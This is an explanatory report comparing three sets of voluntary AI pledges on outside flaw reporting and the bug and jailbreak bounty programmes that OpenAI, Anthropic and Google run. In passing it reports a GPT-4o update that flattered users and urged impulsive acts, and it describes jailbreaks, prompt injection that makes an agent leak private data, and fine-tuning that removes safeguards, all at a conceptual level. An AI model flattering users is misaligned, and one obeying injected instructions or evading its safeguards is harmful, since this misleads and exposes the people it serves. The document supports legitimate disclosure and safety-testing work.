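# How AI companies followed through on their pledges to encourage outside reporting of AI flaws

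## Outside reporting of AI flaws and the three sets of pledges

Third-party reporting is when people outside a company, not hired by it to look for problems, find them in its AI systems and tell the company. Software companies have long taken reports of security bugs this way. Between July 2023 and May 2024, three sets of voluntary pledges extended the practice to AI by encouraging companies to invite outside reports: eight commitments that companies made to the White House, a code of conduct that the G7 group of large economies issued through its Hiroshima Process, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul.

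### Why outsiders find what companies miss

A company tests a model before release for the problems its staff can think of, but customers then use it in ways the staff did not foresee. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a main reason developers cannot find every serious flaw themselves. Outsiders may also know things that a safety team does not. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many discoveries that outsiders made after release. Some independent researchers found weaknesses in models by writing prompts in languages with little training data. Others found that a customer could remove a model's safeguards without being detected by using the company's own fine-tuning service, which trains the model further on the customer's examples.

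Internal testing can also miss ordinary behaviour. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them towards impulsive acts. The company began withdrawing the update three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's explanation that its hands-on testing had not explicitly covered sycophancy and that it had no evaluation to track it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company launched the update anyway because the users who tried it liked it.

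Outside researchers add to the work of an AI company's safety team at little cost, and their reports can let the company fix a problem before anyone exploits it. But companies also have reasons to fear these reports. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues compared AI companies with social media platforms, which could avoid damaging headlines and lawsuits by limiting what researchers could see. Testing can also look like misuse, because someone checking whether a chatbot will explain how to build a weapon types much the same words as someone who wants the weapon. At the time, leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws, and some researchers who tested in good faith lost their accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

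A newer worry is that AI tools now find software bugs so quickly that companies may not be able to fix them all, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. In August 2026 the acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) called for "ruthless prioritization".

### The basic terms

A flaw is any problem in an AI system that could cause harm, including unsafe or biased behaviour as well as security weaknesses. One example is the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and colleagues formally define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The word "implicit" extends the definition to harms that the company has no written rule against. A flaw need not have hurt anyone yet. When it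 does, the resulting event is called an incident.

A security vulnerability is a narrower kind of flaw that lets an attacker break the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. An example is a bug that lets one user read another's chat history. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. For example, a model might refuse a request in English but answer it when it is written in a language that was rare in the training data. Such a jailbreak doesn't expose anyone's data or take a service offline, so a programme built for security vulnerabilities may not clearly cover it.

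Companies receive reports in two main ways. A bug bounty pays outsiders for valid reports of problems within a stated scope, which lists the systems and kinds of problem covered. OpenAI's, for instance, invites reports of vulnerabilities, bugs and security flaws. A vulnerability disclosure policy publicly states how to report a problem, what outsiders may test and what the company will do in return, which may or may not include payment. For example, in its *Vulnerability disclosure policy* for get.gov, a US government website, CISA promises to acknowledge a report within three business days if the reporter leaves contact details.

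Safe harbor is a company's promise not to sue, report or ban people who test its systems in good faith and within stated rules. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) includes sample wording in which the company promises that it "will not recommend or pursue legal action related to your research". CISA wrote the guide with the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

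A legal safe harbor protects researchers from lawsuits but not from losing their accounts, which they need to test a hosted chatbot for long. Longpre and colleagues therefore asked in 2024 for a "technical" safe harbor against suspension alongside the legal one. Many existing promises also cover only security work. IBM (2025) defines good-faith research as testing or investigating "a security flaw or vulnerability", so a person who tests a chatbot for biased answers could not be sure of protection.

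US prosecutors' policy leaves a similar gap. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal anti-hacking law. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* quotes a lawyer for the bug bounty platform HackerOne as saying that the policy does not necessarily cover all AI research. HackerOne (2026) therefore drew up a safe harbor for AI testing in general. A company that adopts it agrees not to take legal action, to waive some restrictive terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else brings a claim against them.

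### Unasked reporters and invited evaluators

Third-party reporting differs from testing by outsiders whom a company chooses. CyberScoop described in January 2026 how OpenAI runs a network of outside red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weak points. The company vets applicants, commissions each piece of work and decides whom to call on. Some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. An independent reporter has no such contract, and could be a security researcher, a doctor or a teenager with a free account who notices something wrong and reports it to the company, perhaps in an area it never thought to have tested.

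A company can give invited evaluators a model before release, when flaws are easiest to fix. But the company picks them, and Longpre and colleagues point to the well-known conflict of interest when an organisation selects its own auditor. They also report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI improved the chance of getting into its access programmes. They base this on informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues, so it is better evidence of how researchers saw the programmes than of how OpenAI ran them.

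A bug bounty falls somewhere between the two. Often anyone can take part, including people the company hasn't invited and doesn't know, but the company sets the scope and decides which reports earn money.

### How software security handles a report

Suppose a researcher finds that changing one number in a web address opens a stranger's chat history. The researcher looks for the company's disclosure policy, perhaps through security.txt, a standard file that tells people where to send reports, then submits a summary and a proof of concept, a demonstration that goes just far enough to show the bug is real.

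CISA advises the company to reply within a set time, such as two to three business days, and to keep these reports separate from customer support, where staff may overlook them. Analysts then triage the report by checking that it is accurate, judging how much harm the bug could do, and ranking it against the others waiting. Engineers then write a fix. It is good practice to let the researcher check that the fix works and to search the product for other bugs of the same class.

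During this time both sides usually keep quiet under an embargo, whose length they can negotiate. The embargo gives engineers time to test the repair, but an attacker may independently find the same bug while customers are unaware of it.

When the bug is then made public, the company or another authorised body assigns it a CVE identifier, a standard number for one publicly disclosed vulnerability. The CVE record can give the root cause as a code from a shared list of weakness types (CWE) and the severity on a shared scale (CVSS). The company also publishes an advisory that tells customers which versions are affected and what to do, and credits the researcher if they agree. Customers then install the fix. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, calls this step deployment and lists it as the last of six phases, after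 discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, and public awareness.

When a bug affects products from several companies, the researcher who found it can go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC or CISA, which contacts the companies and helps them disclose the bug together.

The AI pledges draw on this practice, most visibly on bug bounties. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the text of the July 2023 commitments, allows a company to keep its promise on outside reporting by adding AI systems to its existing bounty programme.

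### Who made which pledge

Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The Seoul commitments began with 16 companies on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, which the UK and South Korea hosted. The UK government added four more companies in February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

| Pledge | Date | Who joined |
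|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| White House commitments | September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| Hiroshima Code | October 2023 | Issued by the G7 governments, with no list of company signatories |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu AI |
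| White House commitments | July 2024 | Apple |
| Seoul commitments | February 2025 | 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia |

Ten companies made both the White House and the Seoul commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Apple and five others made only the White House commitments. The developers that made only the Seoul commitments include xAI, Mistral and all the Chinese companies, so it would be wrong to mark them down for not following the White House ones.

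G7 leaders issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (the Hiroshima Code) on 30 October 2023. In it, the governments "call on" organisations to follow 11 actions, addressing universities, civil society groups and public bodies as well as companies. Rather than signing a list at a summit, an organisation may endorse the Code. Since February 2025 it has also been able to show how it applies the actions by answering a voluntary questionnaire from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries.

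All three sets of pledges are voluntary, and none carries a penalty for a company that does nothing. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor whether companies carried out the White House commitments. The companies intended those commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues. The government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but that did not undo the companies' commitments.

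Wang and colleagues see some use in voluntary measures because companies can try different methods and governments with different legal systems can back the same approach. But not all companies follow through. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had kept another of the Seoul promises, to publish a safety policy for their most advanced models, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Conventional software faces binding rules in some places, such as the EU, where the Cyber Resilience Act requires suppliers to maintain a vulnerability disclosure policy.

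### Two tests of a reporting system

Besides whether a company has somewhere to send a report, one test of how much the pledges achieved is whether reporting is standardised, with a common form, a common severity scale and a known route across companies. Software security comes fairly close, thanks to CVE numbers, the CVSS scale and security.txt. AI reporting was not close when Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for their 2026 paper. OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd had 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, had 53.

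The other test is whether reporting is broad in scope, meaning a company accepts reports of every kind of flaw, not only security vulnerabilities. In the same comparison, Anthropic's HackerOne form and Google's AI form accepted vulnerabilities, while OpenAI accepted vulnerabilities through Bugcrowd and safety incidents through a separate form. A system can pass one test and fail the other. The CVE system is highly standardised but covers only security vulnerabilities. An email address open to all complaints is broad in scope, but the reports it receives have no standard format.

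## What each pledge asks a company to do

The three sets of pledges mention third-party reporting in similar words but commit companies to different things. Under the White House commitments, a company can either start a reward programme for AI weaknesses or add its AI systems to a bug bounty it already runs. The Hiroshima Code only encourages organisations to consider rewards. Companies that made the Seoul commitments promised incentives but did not describe them.

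### The choice in the White House commitment

The fourth White House commitment is headed "Incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". Companies that make it acknowledge that AI systems may still have weaknesses after thorough red-teaming. They commit either to set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" that encourage people to disclose weaknesses, "such as unsafe behaviors", or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounties.

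The "or" makes these alternatives, so a company that adds its chatbot to an existing bounty need not also hold a contest. The word appears in both official versions: the one the White House released in July 2023 and its *Voluntary AI Commitments*, for the eight companies that joined that September. Wang and colleagues nevertheless scored the options as two separate items, and left out the "or" when they quoted the second. Adobe therefore got half marks for adding its image generator, Firefly, to its existing bounty, although the original wording requires nothing more.

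The two options can lead to very different programmes, because only the first mentions unsafe behaviour. A conventional bug bounty rewards security vulnerabilities. A company could take the second option, pay for bugs in its chatbot's website and login system, and reject a report that the model gives dangerous advice.

A year after the first commitments, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who has assessed AI companies' safety work, said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that even a bounty that excludes many problems with models "arguably complies". The same article counts OpenAI's exclusion of model issues from its bounty as a failure to do what the company promised, a reading that also has some support.

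The commitment's heading supports the broader reading because it mentions "issues" as well as vulnerabilities, and so does the opening sentence, which is about weaknesses that red-teaming misses. In their first commitment, companies promised to red-team for misuse and for societal risks such as bias, so the remaining weaknesses could be of those kinds too. But the reporting commitment appears under "Security", next to a promise to protect model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and not under "Safety" or "Trust". The broader reading fits the commitment's purpose better, but a company that took the second option could fairly claim to have kept its promise, because the narrower reading fits the wording.

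The White House's press summary, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), says the companies would be "facilitating" the discovery and reporting of vulnerabilities, and that a "robust reporting mechanism" would let them fix problems quickly. But the commitment itself contains no promise of a permanent mechanism. A company could hold a single weekend contest, and someone who found a flaw the following week might have nowhere to report it.

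### Which models the White House commitments cover

In the July 2023 text, the first seven companies limited the commitments that mention particular models to future generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The examples of that frontier are GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2.

Read literally, this wording excludes every model on the market that day. OpenAI did not have to start a bounty for unsafe behaviour in GPT-4, only in a later and stronger model. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Ee and O'Brien thought the explicit focus on frontier models notable but said the commitments left many details undecided.

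One such detail is what "current" means. If the frontier is fixed at its July 2023 level, the leading companies' later flagship models passed it long ago. If it moves with each new release, a company that always stays slightly behind its strongest competitor never has a model in scope.

The September text instead covers any model more powerful than the best one the same company has produced so far. If a company's best model in September 2023 was much weaker than GPT-4, the September wording, unlike the July wording, would cover an improved version that was still weaker than GPT-4. This made the commitments meaningful for companies that were not competing to build the strongest model in the world. The September text does not extend the new test to the first seven companies.

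The September text also has a new introduction on how companies' responsibilities differ depending on their part in developing and using AI. The commitments hardly changed, and the one on reporting is the same word for word. Wang and colleagues object that some of the eight commitments made little sense for some companies. They cite a company that promised to protect model weights but largely does not develop models.

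The limit on scope may not apply to the second option, which is to add AI systems to an existing bounty. The first option is to offer new bounties, contests or prizes for "systems within scope", but the second refers only to "AI systems". This could mean that a company should add older models as well as new ones, or that it may choose which systems to add, since the commitment does not specify all of them.

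### What the Hiroshima Code encourages

In *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, Inflection AI described the Code as building on the White House commitments. The wording supports this: both texts contain the phrase "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" and refer to the "responsible disclosure of weaknesses". But the obligation is much weaker in the Code.

Outside reporting comes under the second of the G7 Code's 11 actions, which deals with problems that appear once a system is in use. Organisations are "encouraged to consider, for example," making it easier for third parties and users to discover and report "issues and vulnerabilities", possibly by offering rewards. Because the text only encourages organisations to consider these steps, one that considered a bounty and decided against it would still have followed this part of the Code.

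The G7 governments used firmer language for other duties. Under action 2 itself, organisations "should" monitor their systems for vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse, and take appropriate action. Action 6, on security, includes "a commitment to have in place a vulnerability management process". An organisation that follows the Code therefore needs a way to handle security vulnerabilities it learns about, but has no comparable duty to invite outsiders to report them. These firmer duties are voluntary, like the rest of the Code.

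The passage is nevertheless broader than the White House commitment. It mentions users as well as third parties, so it includes a customer who happens to notice a bad answer. It doesn't offer an existing bug bounty as an alternative. It also encourages organisations to document reported incidents and to work with others to reduce the risks they identify, neither of which is in the White House commitment on reporting.

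Under the last sentence of Action 2, mechanisms for reporting vulnerabilities "where appropriate, should be accessible to a diverse set of stakeholders". The Code doesn't define that set, but an invitation-only programme for professional hackers would be hard to reconcile with that wording. A public form that a doctor or a charity could fill in would fit much better. However, the sentence covers only vulnerabilities, while the one about bounties also covers "issues". A company could therefore open its security form to everyone and still have no public route for reports of biased answers.

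The Code applies to "the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies build other products on. Unlike the July White House text, it does not list models that a system must surpass to be covered, so each organisation has to judge whether its systems are advanced enough.

Organisations also don't have to publish anything about the reports they receive. Action 3 calls for transparency reports with details of evaluations, limitations and red-teaming results, but not of flaws that outsiders found. The commitment on monitoring comes from the governments. They promise to develop proposals for tools that help organisations "stay accountable", and the OECD questionnaire came later.

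### Where the Seoul clause stands

The Seoul companies committed "to incentivize third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". This repeats the heading of the fourth White House commitment with a different first verb, but omits the sentences that explain it. AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, has a copy of the full Seoul text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

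The clause is one of eight items in an introductory paragraph, where the companies "affirm their commitment to implement current best practices". The items cover the same subjects as the eight White House commitments, in the same order. The clause repeated an existing promise in fewer words for companies such as Google and OpenAI, which had made the White House commitments. It was a new promise for xAI, Mistral AI and Samsung Electronics, but it did not specify what kind of incentive would count.

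The commitments that were new at Seoul, numbered I to VIII, follow this paragraph. They mostly concern a safety framework, a published policy for managing severe risks. A company has to assess the risks of its models, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain what it will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, it promises not to develop or deploy the model. A company could write a complete framework without mentioning outside reports.

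The separation also affects what companies must make public. In Commitment VII, companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out commitments I to VI, with exceptions for sensitive information, but this doesn't cover the best practices in the introduction. Commitment VIII comes closer to covering outside reporting, because companies must explain how, "if at all", outsiders, including academics and the public, take part in assessing the risks of their models. A company could describe its bug bounty, describe only the experts it hires, or answer that outsiders play no part.

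The Seoul commitments are narrower than the Hiroshima Code in one respect. They cover only "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. They would not cover a specialised system that screens job applicants, and they might not cover an older chatbot that many people still use once newer models have surpassed it.

Anthropic's web page about its voluntary commitments gives some idea of how one company sorted these overlapping promises. In November 2024, Anthropic linked its channels for outside reports to the Hiroshima Code but not to the Seoul commitments, which it linked to risk assessment and information sharing. It still had not linked the channels to Seoul in its July 2026 update. This is only weak evidence that the company thought the Seoul clause unimportant. In 2024 it also did not link the channels to the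 White House commitments, even though one of those eight is specifically about outside reporting.

### The three texts compared

| | White House commitment 4 | Hiroshima Code, action 2 | Seoul best-practices clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should act | The 16 companies that made the commitments | Any organisation developing advanced AI systems | The 20 companies that made the commitments |
| Strength of the verb | "Commit" | "Encouraged to consider" | "Affirm their commitment to implement" |
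| Systems covered | July 2023: models above the industry frontier. September 2023: models above the company's own best. Possibly no such limit for existing bounties | The most advanced AI systems, with no fixed test | Frontier AI only |
| Problems that count | "Issues and vulnerabilities" in the heading; weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors" in the first option | "Issues and vulnerabilities" | "Issues and vulnerabilities" |
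| Incentives | New bounties, contests or prizes, or inclusion in an existing bug bounty | Bounties, contests or prizes, as examples | Unspecified |
| Who may report | Third parties | Third parties and users; channels for vulnerabilities should be open to diverse stakeholders | Third parties |
| Evidence of performance | None specific to outside reporting | None; organisations are encouraged to document reported incidents | None; the promise of public transparency covers only commitments I to VI |

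The White House and Seoul texts use much stronger verbs than the Code. The Code comes closest to covering broad-scope reporting, because it refers to users and diverse stakeholders, but a company can decline that part and still follow the Code.

### A data leak, a jailbreak and biased output

Suppose a researcher finds three problems with a company's newest chatbot, which is advanced enough for all three texts to cover. A bug in the website lets users read one another's chats. A single prompt makes this chatbot and two competitors' chatbots give instructions that their companies trained them to refuse. In a test of several hundred pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, the chatbot gives lower ratings to applicants whose names suggest a particular ethnic group.

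Read strictly, none of the texts obliges a company to accept any particular report. The companies that made the White House and Seoul commitments promised to create incentives for outside reporting, but a company that runs an incentive programme decides its scope. The further a discovery is from conventional security, the more easily a company can refuse the report and still keep its promise.

The data leak is a security vulnerability, which makes it the hardest report to refuse. Conventional bug bounties are meant for such flaws, so a company that took the second White House option would almost certainly have to accept the report. A company that took the first could in theory hold a contest only for unsafe behaviour and exclude the leak, though it would be odd to reject a report that protects its own customers. The Seoul clause explicitly covers "vulnerabilities". Under the Hiroshima Code,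 the company need not invite the report but should act once it knows about the leak.

Whether the White House pledge covers the jailbreak depends largely on which option the company chose. A new bounty for weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors" should cover it. An existing bounty for security vulnerabilities may not, and the company could argue that the word "or" in the pledge allowed it to choose that option. The Seoul clause and the Hiroshima Code both refer to "issues", which easily includes a jailbreak, but neither has a definition that would settle a dispute. If the instructions could help someone cause severe harm, the Seoul companies have another reason to take the report seriously. Under commitment I, their risk assessments should consider how well their safeguards work, though this would not entitle the researcher to a reward or even a reply.

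The other two companies also need to know about the jailbreak, and separate parts of the pledges cover sharing between companies. In their second commitment, the White House companies promise to "work toward" sharing information with one another, including about attempts to get round safeguards. Action 4 of the Hiroshima Code and another item in Seoul's list of best practices have similar aims. None of these provisions requires a company to pass on a particular report, so the researcher would be wise to send it to each of the three companies.

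A report about the biased ratings would be the easiest for a company to refuse. The White House commitments mention bias under red-teaming, public reporting and research, but not under outside reporting. The outside reporting commitment gives unsafe behaviour only as an example of a weakness, so bias could still count. But a company that ran a bounty for dangerous instructions and excluded bias could reasonably argue that it had kept its word.

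The researcher has a stronger argument that bias is covered under the Hiroshima Code. Action 1 lists "harmful bias and discrimination" among the risks organisations should test for, so it would be strange if bias were not an "issue" under action 2. But a company only has to consider inviting such reports. In the Seoul text, "issues" could also include bias, but the list of best practices mentions societal risks only as a subject for the companies' research.

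### What none of the texts specifies

The pledges give researchers little guidance on how to report these findings. None of them contains a reporting form, a list of facts that a report should include, or a scale for judging severity. Companies could keep the same promise with completely different forms, and one company could rate a jailbreak as critical while another rates it as minor and a third treats it as out of scope.

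The pledges set no deadline for acknowledging a report, assessing it or fixing the flaw, and each company decides the amount of any reward. The White House text and the Code both refer to "responsible disclosure", but neither sets a time after which the researcher may publish, so a company could ask for silence for 90 days or indefinitely.

The pledges also offer no legal safe harbor to the people they encourage to report flaws. A company could offer a prize for finding one kind of flaw while its terms of service prohibited testing for others. Wang and colleagues read the White House commitment as requiring companies to support outside research, and policies that make researchers fear legal action would undermine that support. That is a fair reading of the commitment's purpose, but its text promises no protection to a researcher facing a lawsuit or a suspended account.

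Companies did not promise to publish how many reports they receive, what kinds of flaws the reports describe, how many they accept or how long fixes take. In their first commitment, the White House companies promised to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures, which might mean describing a bounty but not publishing its results. A company may therefore have fully kept its promise on outside reporting without leaving public evidence. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies making such pledges publish a report, for example after six months, on what they did to carry out each one.

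## The reporting programmes companies run

The pledges let each company decide which reports it wants, so how a person can report a flaw depends on which company made the model and what kind of flaw it is. By late 2026 companies were taking reports in three ways. Security bounties pay for weaknesses in websites, apps and servers, and most are open to anyone. Special bounties pay for jailbreaks or other safety failures, but they often run for only a few weeks and are limited to people the company has accepted. Companies take all other reports through feedback forms and e-mail addresses, and do not pay for them.

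### OpenAI

OpenAI opened a security bounty on the platform Bugcrowd in April 2023, three months before it made the White House commitments. By the next day, researchers had found 14 vulnerabilities and earned an average of $1,287.50, Fortune (2023) reported. Rewards for a single flaw ranged from $200 to $6,500 depending on severity, with a maximum payout of $20,000, according to TechTarget. By spring 2026 the maximum was $100,000, DIGIT reported. Companies could meet the White House commitment with an existing bounty, so OpenAI could argue that its programme already satisfied it.

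OpenAI's bounty for security flaws did not cover its models' behaviour. Someone who got ChatGPT to explain "how to do bad things" had to report it through a separate form, without payment. OpenAI excluded such problems because, it said, they need a lot of research by specialists, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. The form was still in use when Longpre and colleagues compared reporting systems.

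Some jailbreaks began to earn money, but only in private contests. In August 2025 OpenAI took applications for a contest on GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that, in a clean chat, made the model answer ten questions on biological and chemical dangers without triggering moderation. It also offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts.

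OpenAI (2026) turned a later version of this contest into an ongoing private programme on 9 July and doubled the top reward to $50,000. It started with GPT-5.6 and is meant to continue with later frontier models. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. The programme is a serious offer to a biologist who is good at breaking chatbots, but it's no use to someone who happens to find a jailbreak about explosives.

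OpenAI (2026) made the biggest change to its scope on 25 March, when it opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that may not count as security vulnerabilities. Much of the programme concerns agents, AI systems that browse the web, send messages or otherwise act for a user. In an attack called prompt injection, for example, an attacker might hide instructions in a web page so that another person's agent reads them and sends out that person's private data. OpenAI accepts such a report if the attack works at least half the time. It also pays for reports of model outputs that reveal proprietary information about reasoning, and of ways to evade account bans.

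The top reward for a safety report is $7,500, for severe, consistently reproducible problems submitted with a suggested fix, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. That is less than a tenth of the top reward for a security report. OpenAI's safety and security teams can pass reports to each other if a researcher picks the wrong programme, as SecurityWeek noted.

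OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty officially excludes jailbreaks, but its rules might still allow a reward for some of them. The programme excludes general ways round OpenAI's content policy "without demonstrable safety or abuse impact", such as getting a model to use rude language or give information that anyone can find with a search engine. OpenAI also says it may reward other flaws, case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A researcher could submit a dangerous jailbreak with an obvious fix under that clause, though the rules would allow OpenAI to refuse it.

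Of the three flaws in the earlier example, the data leak would therefore belong in OpenAI's security bounty. The jailbreak could earn up to $50,000 if it concerned biology, worked on every test question and came from an accepted applicant. Otherwise it would probably go to the unpaid form. The biased CV ratings would probably go there too, because a tendency that a model picked up across its training data rarely has a discrete fix.

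### Anthropic

Anthropic was paying for jailbreaks by August 2024, a year before OpenAI's GPT-5 contest. Its *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* described an invite-only bounty that already rewarded people for finding safety problems in its released models. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) therefore seems slightly too strong in reporting that no technology company then had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs.

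The expanded programme offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards across a wide range of topics. Anthropic was most interested in jailbreaks involving weapons of mass destruction and cybersecurity. It gave participants access to safeguards it had not yet released, so they could find flaws before customers relied on the safeguards. The announcement linked the bounty to the White House commitments and the Hiroshima Code.

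These bounties also served as experiments. Anthropic was developing Constitutional Classifiers, a system that screens a chatbot's conversations for dangerous scientific knowledge, and challenged participants to make a protected model answer ten forbidden questions. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it got the model to answer all ten in detail. According to Anthropic, 183 active participants spent over 3,000 hours on the test.

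In February 2025 Anthropic ran a short challenge on a demonstration version of its safeguard against jailbreaks. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with it, and four teams shared $55,000, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. One team passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that was borderline universal, while the other two needed several separate jailbreaks.

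Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $25,000 in May 2025 for an invite-only bounty on updated classifiers. That bounty ended on 18 May, and four days later the company began another for the new Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) also invited reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats that other people had posted on social media. This let the company learn of attacks by people who would never apply to a bounty.

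Another external bounty preceded the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic told Insurance Journal (2026) that testers had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. SecurityWeek reported that, shortly after the release, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got round the model's safety layer. Both accounts could be true, since an attack can work on some requests without being universal.

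In July, when Anthropic made Fable 5 available again worldwide, it invited a wider group of researchers to report jailbreaks. Security researchers can now use a programme on HackerOne to submit potential cyber jailbreaks, which unlock help with hacking. Anthropic announced no rewards for the programme, but it published a draft scale for judging how serious such a jailbreak is. The company is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, according to Quartz (2026).

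The draft adds up scores for four things: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easy it is to find. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers can raise but not lower. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets 0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find it then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner detects the bug. The scale doesn't cover biased answers or biological weapons.

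Conventional security reports go through a separate channel, Anthropic's bug bounty on HackerOne. On 7 May Anthropic (2026) stopped taking new reports through its unpaid disclosure programme and directed people to the bounty, so researchers who would previously have received only thanks may now be paid. The company asks for a working demonstration, pays only the first person to report a flaw, and gives $100 for some reports that lead only to a warning in its documentation. It promises to acknowledge submissions within three business days.

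The move did not widen the scope to cover what Claude writes. The old programme excluded "content issues with model prompts and responses", and the bounty excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Anthropic asks people to e-mail such problems to "modelbugbounty", with enough detail for staff to reproduce them. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives a different address, "usersafety", for the same purpose. In June 2026 Anthropic's security.txt file linked to both that policy and the HackerOne form, so a researcher might reasonably write to either address.

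| Programme | Route | Who may report | What it accepts | Reward | Main dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Security bounty | Anyone, through Bugcrowd | Security vulnerabilities | Up to $20,000 at launch; up to $100,000 by spring 2026 | April 2023 |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Special bounty | Researchers, through Bugcrowd | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | Up to $7,500 | 25 March 2026 |
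| OpenAI biology bounties | Special bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks on biological risks | Up to $25,000; up to $50,000 from July 2026 | GPT-5 contest in August 2025; ongoing programme from 9 July 2026 |
| OpenAI safety form | Unpaid | Anyone | Harmful model behaviour | None | April 2023 |
| Anthropic bug bounty | Security bounty | Anyone who meets the rules, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code | Depends on the flaw; $100 for some minor reports | Replaced the unpaid programme on 7 May 2026 |
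| Anthropic jailbreak bounties | Special bounty | Mostly invited researchers | Universal jailbreaks, mainly on weapons of mass destruction | Up to $15,000 in 2024; up to $25,000 in 2025 | August 2024, February and May 2025, June 2026 |
| Anthropic cyber jailbreak programme | Special programme | Security researchers, through HackerOne | Jailbreaks that unlock hacking help from Fable 5 | None announced | July 2026 |
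| Anthropic safety e-mail addresses | Unpaid | Anyone | Jailbreaks and other safety problems | None promised | In use by August 2024 |

Anthropic announced embedded evaluators in October 2026, and OpenAI did so in November. These are outside specialists whom a company lets in to examine its models and safety work. Unlike people who send in unsolicited reports, they work within limits the company has agreed to, as other invited evaluators do.

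### Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and other signatories

Other large companies differ mainly in whether they treat AI flaws as a separate subject. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) read the published disclosure policies of 264 AI companies and tracked changes up to August 2025. They put Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic among only nine "active supporters", which welcome AI reports and give researchers extra guidance on what to look for.

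Google has a separate Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program for ways of misusing its products, and scores reports on impact and probability. It welcomes reports of model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by studying its answers, because the model's design and weights are valuable property. It rejects reports of jailbreaks, partly because a jailbreak affects only the "user's own session" and partly because jailbreaks may be impossible to fix completely.

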